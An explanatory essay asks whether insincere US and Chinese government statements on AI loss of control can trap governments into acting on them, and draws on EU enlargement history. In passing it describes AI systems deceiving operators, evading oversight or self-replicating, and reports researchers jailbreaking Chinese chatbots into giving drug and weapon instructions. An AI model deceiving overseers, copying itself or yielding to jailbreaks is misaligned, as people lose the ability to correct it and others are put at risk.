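# Rhetorical entrapment: whether insincere government statements about AI risk constrain later policy

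## What Washington and Beijing have said about AI risk, and why they may not have meant it

Rhetorical entrapment occurs when a government has to act on its earlier public arguments although it would now prefer not to. The idea comes from research on international norms, where scholars noticed that even insincere promises sometimes shaped later policy. Since 2023, American and Chinese leaders have warned several times that artificial intelligence (AI) could become dangerous. Critics in both countries suspect that many of these warnings are tactical statements, which a government makes for the advantage they bring, whether or not it believes them. The question is whether a warning about AI still affects later policy if the government didn't mean it.

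Many of the warnings concern loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The system might, for example, deceive its operators or copy itself to other machines. Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the system to do harm.

### Four statements, 2023 to 2026

Chinese president Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. The text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), lists recommendations to all countries, including that research and development organisations should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and "unilateral coercive measures".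 These objections were clearly aimed at the United States, which had tightened its limits on chip exports to China that same week.

The initiative was also clearly aimed at developing countries, for which the ministry requested more "representation and voice". The International Business Times led its report of the launch with the call for "equal rights" to develop AI. Five days after the launch, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, sent the text to the Secretary-General for circulation in the General Assembly as the United Nations document *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese political language, treats the choice of a Belt and Road gathering for the launch as a sign that China aimed to win partners and export its technology. One reason to think China was sincere is that its diplomats had used similar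 language before they had an initiative to promote. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, quotes Zhang warning the UN Security Council in July 2023 of a "runaway wild horse" and calling for humans to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments".

The American statement of that autumn was far more detailed. On 30 October 2023, Biden (2023) defined "dual-use foundation models" in *Executive Order 14110* as large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. One of the three risks he listed was "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Biden gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to require developers of these models to report their training plans, their security measures and the results of red-team tests, in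 which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The reports had to include any tests for "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Until the secretary set another threshold, the requirement applied to any model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations.

Critics read American safety language as an attempt to slow a rival, and parts of Biden's order fit that reading. Biden wrote that rapid progress in AI compels the United States "to lead", and he told the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rent their computers to train large models. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 essay by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that some Chinese observers see a general pattern in which the United States proposes guardrails when its technological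 lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. American critics have a different complaint. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, Swanson (2026) warned of a partnership between government and large AI companies "under the guise of safety", though he was criticising 2026 policy, not Biden's order.

Biden's executive order suggests that his officials meant what they said. It imposed a reporting duty on American companies. It also covered models whose developers had added safeguards, closing a loophole that few members of the public would have noticed. Paul Scharre, in his 2023 annotation of the order for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explained that a user can often train the safeguards away for a few hundred dollars. Officials who wanted only to look responsible had little need to cover those models. President Donald Trump rescinded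 the order on 20 January 2025.

Days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the best-known multilateral statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" to identify and understand these risks and "as appropriate act".

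The declaration required very little of its signatories, so some of them may have signed to pre-empt regulation rather than to prepare it. They endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and left each country to classify risks according to "national circumstances". A government under pressure to legislate could point to the summit instead. However, the phrase about alignment comes from technical research on AI safety, and a government that wanted only publicity could have held out for vaguer wording. A smaller group went somewhat further on 2 November in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement on cooperation between governments and AI companies on testing. Its list of participants includes the United States but not China, which is weak evidence of Chinese indifference because the list only shows who attended one session.

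Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called on the world to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified this as his first known mention of loss of control over AI specifically. He had raised the risk at a closed session of the party leadership in January, but only in relation to future technologies in general.

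The rest of the speech gave critics ample material. Xi celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body with 29 founding members, and objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also in DigiChina, called WAICO "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning Chinese models and hardware. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, likewise read the event as a pitch for a non-Western order, aimed mainly at poorer countries.

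Some Americans allege a cruder motive. A 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece, *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*, placed Chinese state media and two Chinese academics who had discussed AI risk with Senator Bernie Sanders in one coalition with a single objective: "Slow America down." The evidence is thin. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, reported that experts found it far-fetched to say China was driving American opposition to data centres, and that state media were more probably exploiting an existing dispute. The charge also concerns state media and academics, and it does little to explain a speech in which Xi urged faster AI development everywhere.

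### The dispute over Chinese sincerity

The sceptics' strongest evidence is Chinese regulation. In a China Media Project article of July 2025, Colville examined standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, had issued that March in the name of AI safety. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values" are listed first, ahead of the dangers foreign researchers usually have in mind. Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that had signed a much-praised safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to these standards, and Colville infers that the signatories probably understood "safety" in the regulator's sense.

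He added two pieces of evidence later that year. His team got DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots to produce instructions for making drugs and weapons within about five minutes, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. He also found an official commentary on a new Chinese safety framework, in which an expert chosen by the regulator wrote that the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. The commentary is stronger evidence because the expert stated a commercial purpose outright, while weak safeguards can have many causes. But a commercial purpose does not rule out real concern about safety, since aircraft makers also want foreign customers to trust their safety record.

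McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026) that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety".

Those who take the Chinese statements seriously point to language that foreigners were unlikely to read. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces the views of three senior scientists, mostly through Chinese-language speeches and articles that nobody promoted abroad. One of them, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, told an audience in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". The essay argues that such remarks would be a very poor way to deceive foreigners. This is a good argument that the scientists were sincere, but the government may not share their convictions. The MIRI memo quotes a source closer to the government, a September 2026 framework from TC260, the national committee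 for cybersecurity standards. Its drafters described AI that improves itself and asked whether the technology might develop beyond human control.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) shows that even observers at the same conference disagreed about how seriously China takes AI safety. Alvin Wang Graylin reports that people close to the regulators define safety in practice as "security and information control", and that loss of control is largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI companies. Paul Triolo calls Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that test advanced models. Both accounts can be true, because Graylin describes regulators and companies, while Triolo's evidence comes mainly from state-backed laboratories and universities.

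AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* shows the same unevenness in a single institution. China launched its counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes in February 2025, with a former vice foreign minister and the country's only Turing Award winner among its leaders. By October it had no dedicated staff or budget and no website in Chinese, which suggests it was aimed mainly at foreigners. Yet one of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had published a detailed framework for managing the risks of advanced AI and tested models against it.

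### Why sincerity is hard to observe

A government that fears losing control of AI has reason to use the same words as one that merely wants to look responsible. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Chinese leaders have more cause to worry about them and also more to gain from reassuring foreign customers. Either motive would explain the speech Xi gave, and Lu left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic".

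China's political system adds a further obstacle. Logogram points out that prudent experts keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and that some repeat a message on instruction whether or not they agree with it. Their public remarks are most informative when the leadership has not yet settled on a view, but outsiders often cannot tell whether it has.

Officials within a government also disagree with each other and change their minds. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reports that Vice President JD Vance and other senior American officials openly mocked AI safety at first. The administration took it more seriously in spring 2026, after the American company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities. There is therefore no single answer to whether "the United States" believed its warnings in that period. Chinese commentators also question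 American sincerity. In August 2026, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV demanded a clear distinction between "genuine security threats" and other motives, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

Conduct is better evidence of sincerity than words, but it is not conclusive. Several Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave them with fewer resources for safety testing. If they are right, a developer who cares about safety may still test too little. Conversely, a regulator may test models thoroughly in order to suppress political speech.

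A government's warning raises three separate questions: whether the government meant it, whether it acted on it, and whether anyone later held the government to it. The Chinese-language speeches bear on the first question, and Colville's chatbot tests bear on the second. Rhetorical entrapment concerns the third, which can be answered without answering the first. Graylin makes a similar argument about possible agreements with China. He thinks the sceptics are "right about motive but wrong about consequence", because a shared test of AI models, for instance, could still give each side something to check.

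### How definite the statements are

Whether anyone can hold a government to its statements depends largely on how definite they are. The most definite statements specify who will do what, preferably by when, so that an outsider can check. A general duty sets a direction but includes no test of compliance, and an expression of concern acknowledges a danger without committing anyone to anything.

| Statement | Key words or requirement | Grade |
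|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, reporting rule (October 2023) | Commerce secretary must make developers report, within 90 days | Named act |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023) | Developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | General duty |
| Bletchley Declaration, on cooperation (November 2023) | Governments "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" | General duty |
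| Bletchley Declaration, on risk (November 2023) | "unintended issues of control" | Expression of concern |
| Xi's Shanghai speech (July 2026) | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | General duty |

Only Biden's order reaches the top grade. Xi's sentence obliges a government to keep improving measures that he did not name, so no critic could show when it had failed to do so. In the same speech, he promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system. These offers to the Global South were specific enough to check, unlike his remarks on loss of control. This fits the critics' account of his motives, although any leader would find it easier to promise a number of training places than to specify what would keep an AI system under control.

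The Chinese texts complicate the grading a little because they promise that AI will "always" remain under human control. This promise sets no procedure, but a single public failure would contradict it. However, the 2023 initiative makes developers responsible for maintaining that control, so a government could blame a company for the failure.

A shared vocabulary can also hide different commitments. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including Biden's order and the Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a window of 15 tokens (words or fixed phrases) through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared together. For each pair they calculated normalised pointwise mutual information, which in its standard form is

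NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] / (−ln p(x, y))

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means that two terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means that they appear only together. Guo and Zhang discarded weak links, drew the rest as a network, and measured how central each term was in it.

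In the European texts, the closest neighbour of "safety" was "health", at 0.517. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.383, followed by "reliability". The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability", at 0.242. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments apply the same word to different things: in Europe, a product that must not injure people; in the United States, a system that must perform dependably; and in China, a social order that AI must not disturb.

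The evidence for the three results varies in strength. "Health" appears in 975 windows of the European texts, and "safety" also appears in 715 of them. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows of the American texts, 14 of which also contain "safety". If the window advances one token at a time, a single use of a word appears in 15 windows, so the American finding may rest on one sentence. The Chinese result rests on somewhat more text, with "stability" in 135 windows, and it agrees with what Colville and Graylin found using other methods. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts describe an ideal of governance and may differ from enforcement.

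The Chinese result matters most to anyone who later wants to invoke these statements, because an official who promised *anquan* can answer a charge of neglect by pointing to strict content rules. "Control" has a similar weakness. Arcesati notes that the Chinese term for "controllable" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi used a narrower term, *shikong* (loss of control), in his July 2026 speech, and Arcesati thinks it probably means AI systems that misbehave. But an essay published the day before the speech in the party's leading theory journal leaned towards a broader idea of human control that also includes preserving human judgment and power.

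## How rhetorical entrapment works, and how governments escape it

A loose phrase such as "human control" constrains a government only if somebody later holds the government to it. The main theory of how this happens comes from the dispute over admitting the former communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe to the European Union (EU), known as the European Community until 1993. In the 1990s, most member states had selfish reasons to keep these countries out and the bargaining power to do it. Yet in 1998 they opened membership talks with five of them. Schimmelfennig (2001), in *The Community Trap*, argued that the member states' own speeches over decades had left them unable to refuse.

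### From promise to compliance

Rhetorical entrapment begins when a government declares its support for a standard that its community shares, such as the principle that European democracies may join the EU. The government may believe in the standard or may only want credit for endorsing it. Later, it faces a decision where it would rather deviate because following the standard would hurt its interests. Critics then expose the gap between its words and its actions, which Schimmelfennig calls shaming. A sincere government corrects itself out of shame, while an insincere one complies, or at least stops resisting, because it fears for its "standing and reputation in the community", though its preferences haven't changed.

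The critics need not be sincere either. Their method is rhetorical action, which means strategically using arguments from shared norms to advance their own interests. A country that hopes to sell more machinery to Poland can demand Polish membership in the name of European unity, and the argument is persuasive because of the norm, whatever the country's motive.

Shaming works only on governments that Schimmelfennig describes as "weakly socialized". They generally identify with their community, but that identity does not determine what they want in a particular dispute. A government with no attachment to the community would ignore the criticism, and one that had fully absorbed the norm would never need shaming. A weakly socialized government has a practical reason to look consistent, because if others catch it invoking principles only when convenient, its next appeal to principle will convince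 fewer people.

Several other processes can produce the same behaviour as entrapment. Persuasion changes a government's mind, whereas an entrapped government keeps its opinion but stops voicing it. Internalisation goes further than persuasion, because the government follows the norm out of habit and no longer weighs the disadvantages. Legal obligation requires a binding text and sometimes a court, but no court could have ordered the EU to admit Poland.

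The concept closest to rhetorical entrapment is rhetorical coercion, which the political scientists Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson introduced in 2007. It occurs when a speaker leaves an opponent with no reply that the public would accept. The speaker can build the argument from any value the public holds, whereas entrapment depends on what the opponent has already endorsed. Critics could use rhetorical coercion against a government that had never mentioned loss of control over AI, but they could not entrap it without an earlier statement.

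### How the opponents of eastern enlargement fell silent

When communist rule collapsed in 1989, the European Community had 12 members. Only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted to make an early and firm promise of membership to the new democracies. Schimmelfennig calls these three the "drivers" and the nine reluctant members the "brakemen".

Self-interest explains most of the division. Germany produced 27% of the EU's economic output in 1996 but supplied 41% of its exports to the region. Spain, Portugal and Ireland sold the region very little and competed with it in industries such as textiles. Along with Greece, they also benefited most from the EU budget, about 80% of which went to farm support and aid to poorer regions. Because the candidates were so poor and agricultural, admitting them under unchanged rules would have raised the budget by between a fifth and two-thirds. France feared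 that the newcomers would side with Germany. Britain's enthusiasm was also self-interested, since its Conservative governments of the time hoped that enlargement would make the EU looser.

The brakemen were also in the stronger position. The EU accounted for 40% to 65% of most candidates' trade, while the candidates accounted for at most 5%, on average, of EU members' external trade. Closing their markets in protest would have hurt the candidates more than the EU. They could warn that exclusion would bring chaos to Europe's borders, but this was a weak threat from reformers who badly wanted stability at home. Germany could not threaten to act alone either, because the region accounted for only 9% of its trade and its EU partners for well over half.

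The first deal reflected this imbalance. From December 1991 the EU signed association agreements, which opened its markets to industrial goods but made exceptions for farm products, textiles, coal, iron and steel, the sectors in which the candidates could compete. The agreements mentioned membership as the candidates' objective, but the EU was careful not to adopt it as its own.

The candidates could quote a long record of statements. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community in 1958 had appealed to "the other peoples of Europe who share their ideal" and given "any European state" the right to apply. During the Cold War, this invitation required nothing of the members because the eastern countries could not accept it. François Mitterrand, soon to be president of France, said in 1980 that the existing Europe was only "a second-best option". In December 1989, a month after the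 Berlin Wall fell, EU leaders declared at Strasbourg that their objective was still "overcoming the divisions of Europe". None of the declarations after the Cold War explicitly promised membership, but the new governments interpreted them as promises.

Those governments also cited precedents. Hungary argued that the EU had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons despite economic problems, and Central European negotiators noted that agreements with Greece and Turkey in the early 1960s had mentioned future membership. They had supporters inside the EU. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher said in 1990 that Europeans could not call these countries part of Europe and then claim their club was too exclusive to admit them. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), mocked governments that made "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and then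 opposed trade concessions on Monday.

The brakemen struggled to find a respectable objection to enlargement. They could not reject the ideal of a united democratic Europe, because their own membership rested on it. France argued that the EU should deepen its integration before admitting new members. This was awkward for Britain, which wanted less integration, but Germany and the Commission wanted both deeper integration and more members. The brakemen also could not easily question the democratic credentials of Václav Havel or Lech Wałęsa, the former dissidents who now led Czechoslovakia and Poland. The candidates were not ready to join, but nobody proposed to admit them at once, and their not being ready was no reason to refuse them a promise of later membership.

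France shows how a small concession could grow. According to the memoirs of Mitterrand's adviser Hubert Védrine, the president found it morally awkward to keep resisting German and eastern pressure. So in 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland declaring its support for their EU membership. It kept obstructing any commitment by the EU as a whole, but Hungary's prime minister could now announce, "I have confidence in the French President's word."

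The Commission pressed in a similar way. It exceeded its negotiating instructions by writing into the draft association agreements that they would help the candidates towards membership, and no member state formally objected. In June 1992 it sent EU leaders a report that treated enlargement almost as a settled aim, and they attached the report to their summit conclusions. At Copenhagen in June 1993, the leaders agreed that the associated countries "shall become members" once they had stable democracies and working market economies and could apply EU law. Talks with the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia opened in March 1998.

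The opponents of EU enlargement stopped disputing eventual membership, but at the same summits governments still fought hard over minor trade concessions. Belgium, France and Italy declared in September 1997 that the EU had to reform its institutions before it enlarged, but they took care to deny that they wanted to block enlargement. If the candidates had persuaded the opponents, the opponents would probably have been more generous over trade as well.

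Voters played little part in this. Public support for enlargement was low and falling, and no government risked losing an election by opposing it. The brakemen worried about their standing with other governments, with EU institutions and, in the French case, with the societies of Central and Eastern Europe.

### Four conditions and an illustration

Rhetorical entrapment depends on four conditions:

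1. The government has made a definite public commitment.
2. Someone is able and willing to invoke it.
3. The government cares about the opinion of an audience that will hear the complaint.
4. The government has no way out that is cheaper than complying.

Eastern enlargement met the first condition only gradually. In 1989, the candidates had little more than ceremonial language and a right to apply. They and their allies used that language to obtain somewhat firmer statements, such as the French treaties of 1991, and then used those statements to obtain the promise at Copenhagen. A vague commitment can be enough to start with if someone keeps pressing for a more exact one.

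A simple comparison of costs shows how the conditions fit together. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let k be the cost of complying, p the chance that someone exposes the government if it breaks its word, r the standing it would then lose, and w the cost of its cheapest way out. The government complies when

k < p × r and k < w

The chance of exposure, p, rises when the commitment is definite and someone is ready to invoke it. The loss of standing, r, depends on how much the government values its audience.

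Suppose that a government would lose 4 by complying with its promise and 10 in standing if it were caught breaking it, and that the chance of exposure is 0.8. Its expected loss from breaking the promise is then 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it would lose 6 by taking the least damaging way out, the government complies, because 4 is less than both 8 and 6. Now suppose that the promise is worded so loosely that the government would lose only 1 by reinterpreting it. The expected loss from open defiance is still 8, but the government can now reinterpret the promise and lose 3 less than it would by complying.

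The same numbers help explain why the drivers preferred small steps. A single demand with a burden of 9 would fail, since 9 is more than 8, but three successive demands with a burden of 3 each would all succeed. A far-sighted government would add up the steps and resist at the start, but Schimmelfennig notes that the brakemen did not expect to have to honour their commitment for a long time.

A government that believes in its promise may find it less painful to keep, which lowers k. But sincerity is not a separate quantity in the comparison, so a cynical government with the same costs would make the same choice.

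### Turkey as the hard case

Turkey had a much weaker claim on European sympathy than Poland or Hungary. It was poorer and more agricultural than any EU member, and with more than 70 million people it was likely to become the largest member by the time it joined. Its democracy was unstable, and many conservative politicians objected to admitting a mostly Muslim country. Germany's Christian Democrats wanted to offer a "privileged partnership" instead of membership.

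The EU had nonetheless agreed in 1963 to consider Turkish accession. It left Turkey off its list of candidates in 1997 and reversed that decision in 1999, but entrapment had little to do with the change. Turkey's human rights record had barely improved, but Turkey had threatened to stop the EU from using NATO facilities, and new officeholders in Germany and Greece were friendlier to Turkey.

Whatever its motives, the EU had now made Turkey a definite promise. Saatçioğlu (2012), in *The EU’s “Rhetorical Entrapment” in Enlargement Reconsidered*, quotes the 1999 text, under which Turkey would join "on the basis of the same criteria" as other candidates. In December 2002, EU leaders promised to open talks "without delay" if they decided in December 2004, on the Commission's advice, that Turkey met the political criteria. This promise was far more exact than anything the Central Europeans could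 quote in 1989.

Turkey passed eight packages of legislative reforms and two of constitutional reforms. The reforms abolished the death penalty, widened political freedoms and gave the Kurdish minority more cultural rights. Turkey's leaders then demanded that the EU keep its side of the bargain, and Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said that a refusal would prove the EU was "a Christian club". The European Commission found in October 2004 that Turkey sufficiently met the criteria, and in December EU leaders agreed to open membership talks in 2005.

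The political climate worsened before the talks began. French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution, which many took as a vote against enlargement too. Turkey lost a supportive government in a German election. Cyprus, which Turkey refused to recognise, had joined the EU and gained a vote. The talks still opened in October 2005. Schimmelfennig's explanation, quoted by Saatçioğlu, is that the opponents "could not legitimately block the path to accession" once Turkey had reformed.

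Turkey soon gave them a legitimate reason. In July 2005 it had signed a protocol extending its customs union with the EU to Cyprus, but it kept out Cypriot ships and aircraft. In November 2006 the Commission recommended freezing eight chapters of the negotiations, each covering one area of EU policy, and the foreign ministers agreed on 11 December. Turkey's supporters had argued for years that promises must be kept, and they now had to accept the same argument against Turkey. This kind of escape, called release, is possible when the party invoking a promise has broken its own side of it.

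Saatçioğlu disputes that entrapment explains even the decision to open talks, citing the terms that EU leaders attached in December 2004. The talks were to be "open-ended", with no guarantee of membership, and the EU could apply permanent safeguards to the movement of workers, regional aid and farm policy. Turkish leaders had campaigned against such terms, arguing that no previous candidate had faced them. In Saatçioğlu's view, EU leaders would have treated Turkey equally if democratic norms had governed their decision. Instead, they bargained over how to limit the burden on themselves, while facing public opposition at home, including in Austria, where 76% of people opposed the talks.

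Bargaining convincingly explains the terms of the talks, including what the opponents received for agreeing to them. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the talks opened, because it does not fully explain why the opponents accepted that exchange when each of them could have refused. The EU kept its most precise promise, to open talks if Turkey met the political criteria. Its promise of equal treatment was vaguer, which left the opponents room to bargain.

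### The ways out

Governments rarely escape a commitment by rejecting the norm behind it. *Rhetorical adaptation and resistance to international norms* describes how states use a norm's own content to resist pressure, and sorts their responses into norm disregard, avoidance, interpretation and signalling. Changes in politics or in the other side's conduct can also free a government from its commitment. The EU's dealings with its neighbours include examples of six ways to escape.

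| Way out | Example | What makes it costly |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpret the norm | EU leaders made Turkey's membership talks "open-ended" | Clear wording leaves less room |
| Deny that the norm applies | Védrine argued that Turkey "is not a European country" | The EU had already accepted Turkey as a candidate |
| Invoke a competing norm | France wanted deeper integration before new members | Critics may support both norms, as Germany did |
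| Change government | Angela Merkel campaigned against full Turkish membership | The new government inherits the state's formal promises |
| Leave the community | A government stops seeking the other members' approval | It may lose influence and benefits |
| Claim release | The EU froze eight chapters after Turkey shut out Cypriot ships | Other members must agree that the breach was real |

Schimmelfennig stresses that a government can damage itself by using these arguments carelessly. Its excuse has to fit its conduct and its statements at other times and about other countries. An EU member that called Turkey non-European in 2004 had to explain why it had accepted Turkey as a candidate in 1999.

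How easily a new government can abandon a commitment depends on the commitment's form. Merkel's election did not stop Turkey's EU accession talks, because the EU had made the promise and every member had agreed to it. Biden issued his AI order on his own authority as president, so his successor could rescind it alone.

A government can also keep affirming a norm while acting against it. Sandra Lavenex, in Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, calls this "organized hypocrisy" and finds it in European asylum policy. The EU has built an elaborate system for protecting refugees but has also invested heavily in keeping them from reaching it. In the same debate, Schimmelfennig replied that the EU is a community of European states, which owes refugees legal protection but does not have to treat them as members. He thinks this is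 why refugees' advocates find the hypocrisy hard to expose. His reply also helps explain what it takes to be "able" to invoke a commitment. A refugee at the border lacks the standing Poland had as a future member with friends inside the EU.

### Where entrapment is most likely

EU enlargement was an unusually favourable case for rhetorical entrapment. The EU is a strong community with an explicit set of values. Its governments meet constantly, which makes inconsistency easier to notice, and they expect to keep meeting for decades, which makes a bad reputation more damaging. The norm was also fairly clear, since most observers could agree on whether a country held free elections.

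Membership is also a constitutive issue, meaning it concerns what the community is and who belongs to it. Leuffen and colleagues quote Schimmelfennig's view that shaming becomes easier when an issue involves "fundamental questions of community purpose". Governments are harder to shame in disputes over fishing quotas or technical standards, because they openly expect each other to pursue their own interests there.

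Technical and global organisations satisfy these conditions less often than regional ones. Their members may share a procedure or a problem without sharing political values, and some of these organisations rarely meet. This makes it harder to hold the United States and China to what they have said about AI. Both belong to global bodies, but neither depends on the other for its political identity.

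Publicity has a more uncertain effect, because it helps the critics only if the public is on their side. Schimmelfennig argued in 2003 that the community's influence on a decision grows as the decision becomes more public. In the 2024 debate, he acknowledged that enlargement became a subject of mass politics after the French referendum of 2005, and that governments under strong pressure at home are harder to shame in Brussels.

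### What silence can prove

Entrapment is difficult to demonstrate because successful cases leave little evidence. Schimmelfennig admits that he has no direct evidence of what the brakemen were thinking, and that the absence of objections is often his most important indicator. But governments keep quiet for many reasons. They may agree with a proposal, think it too distant to matter, or save their effort for the negotiations over money.

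Two kinds of evidence make entrapment more plausible than these alternatives. Védrine's memoirs give a first-hand report of discomfort, although they cover only one government. The EU also chose among the candidates roughly as its norms required. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, gave all five countries invited to concrete talks in 1997 its top score for political rights and its second-best for civil liberties. Of the five associated countries the EU held back, only Lithuania had the same scores, and the Commission cited its weaker economy. Selection by democratic merit fits a norm-based account but does not show that anyone felt trapped.

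A study of the European Parliament illustrates how ambiguous silence can be. In *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse*, Hunter, Wunsch and Bélanger coded more than 1,700 statements on enlargement from 2019 to 2024. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members who already favoured enlargement extended their arguments from Ukraine to Moldova and Georgia and, less strongly, to the Western Balkans. Sceptics did not start supporting enlargement. The radical-right group Identity and Democracy had organised several debates on Ukraine, but it largely stopped discussing the country and mentioned it only eight times after June 2022.

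Hunter and colleagues treat this silence as an escape from entrapment, whereas Schimmelfennig treats silence as a sign of it. The two readings are compatible because the settings differ. When governments decide unanimously, a minister who says nothing lets the proposal pass, but a party in parliament can say nothing and still vote against it. Silence is therefore good evidence of entrapment only where it amounts to consent in practice. The supporters in the study are also doubtful examples of entrapment, since the pressure from their own statements was towards something they already wanted.

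The main rival explanation is that enlargement served the interests of existing members. Moravcsik and Vachudova (2003), in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement*, accept that idealism played a supporting role but think it flourished because it cost little. The ten countries then due to join had a combined gross domestic product less than 5% of the EU's. They would bring 100 million consumers into its market and make its borders more stable. One estimate put the long-term gain for existing members at about €10 billion, well above the cost to the budget.

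Moravcsik and Vachudova also show that existing members shifted much of the remaining cost onto the newcomers. The EU capped payments from its budget at 4% of each new member's GDP, phased in farm subsidies slowly and delayed the free movement of workers. If a government opposed to enlargement foresaw these terms in 1993, it had less to fear from enlargement than Schimmelfennig supposes.

The timing favours Schimmelfennig to some extent. The EU made its promise in 1993 and opened talks in 1998, before anyone could calculate the effects of reforming its spending. Spain and Portugal consented without knowing whether they would lose money. A gain for the EU as a whole does not explain why the probable losers agreed before the others had offered them compensation. But the rival account suggests that rhetoric achieved less. If the terms could protect the brakemen later, they risked relatively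 little by complying, and even a modest fear of embarrassment might have been enough to move them.

A more demanding test examines cases where any failure of the theory should be visible. Ulrich Sedelmeier, another contributor to Leuffen and colleagues, collected 11 episodes in which EU or NATO members formally vetoed a step towards another country's accession. If entrapment works, a liberal democracy should veto a candidate only for reasons the community's norms allow. Vetoes for purely national reasons should come from governments that have moved away from those norms.

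Three of the 11 episodes fit this expectation, four contradict it and four are unclear. Cyprus had a legitimate complaint when it blocked parts of Turkey's EU talks, because Turkey had not applied its agreement with the EU to Cyprus. Greece had no such complaint when it stopped North Macedonia from joining NATO and starting EU talks because of the country's name. Greece was a liberal democracy, yet it used its veto to win a bilateral dispute and held out for about a decade until North Macedonia changed its name.

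Schimmelfennig objects that formal vetoes are rare and that governments usually express their opposition informally, well before a vote. Counting vetoes does bias the test against him, because an entrapped government never casts one. The sample therefore cannot show how often entrapment succeeds, only that an established democracy inside a close community can defy the norm for years with bearable consequences.

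### When leaders stop caring about approval

The debate published by Leuffen and colleagues began with the worry that the theory had depended on the political mood of the 1990s. Antoaneta Dimitrova argues that it still explains a good deal. Ukraine applied to join the EU five days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, although the EU had previously ruled out its candidacy. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told European audiences that Ukrainians were fighting for European values, and EU leaders soon repeated the argument. They made Ukraine a candidate in June 2022 and agreed to open talks in December 2023. By then Charles Michel, who chaired the leaders' meetings, was endorsing the view that "Europe must keep its promises".

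Security is an obvious alternative explanation. Dimitrova responds that the United States, Britain and Canada supported Ukraine without offering it membership of any organisation, and that earlier Russian pressure in the Western Balkans had not led the EU to speed up enlargement there. These points are fair, but the war strengthened the moral and strategic arguments at the same time, so the Ukrainian case cannot separate their effects.

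Shaming by appeal to liberal values did not work on Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, who had spent a decade describing his system as an "illiberal" democracy. He threatened for weeks to veto the talks with Ukraine, then left the room while the other leaders approved them. According to Dimitrova, his compromise involved the release of €10.2 billion that the Commission had withheld from Hungary over the rule of law. She concludes that rhetorical action works only if leaders gain legitimacy at home, as well as abroad, from respecting the community's core values.

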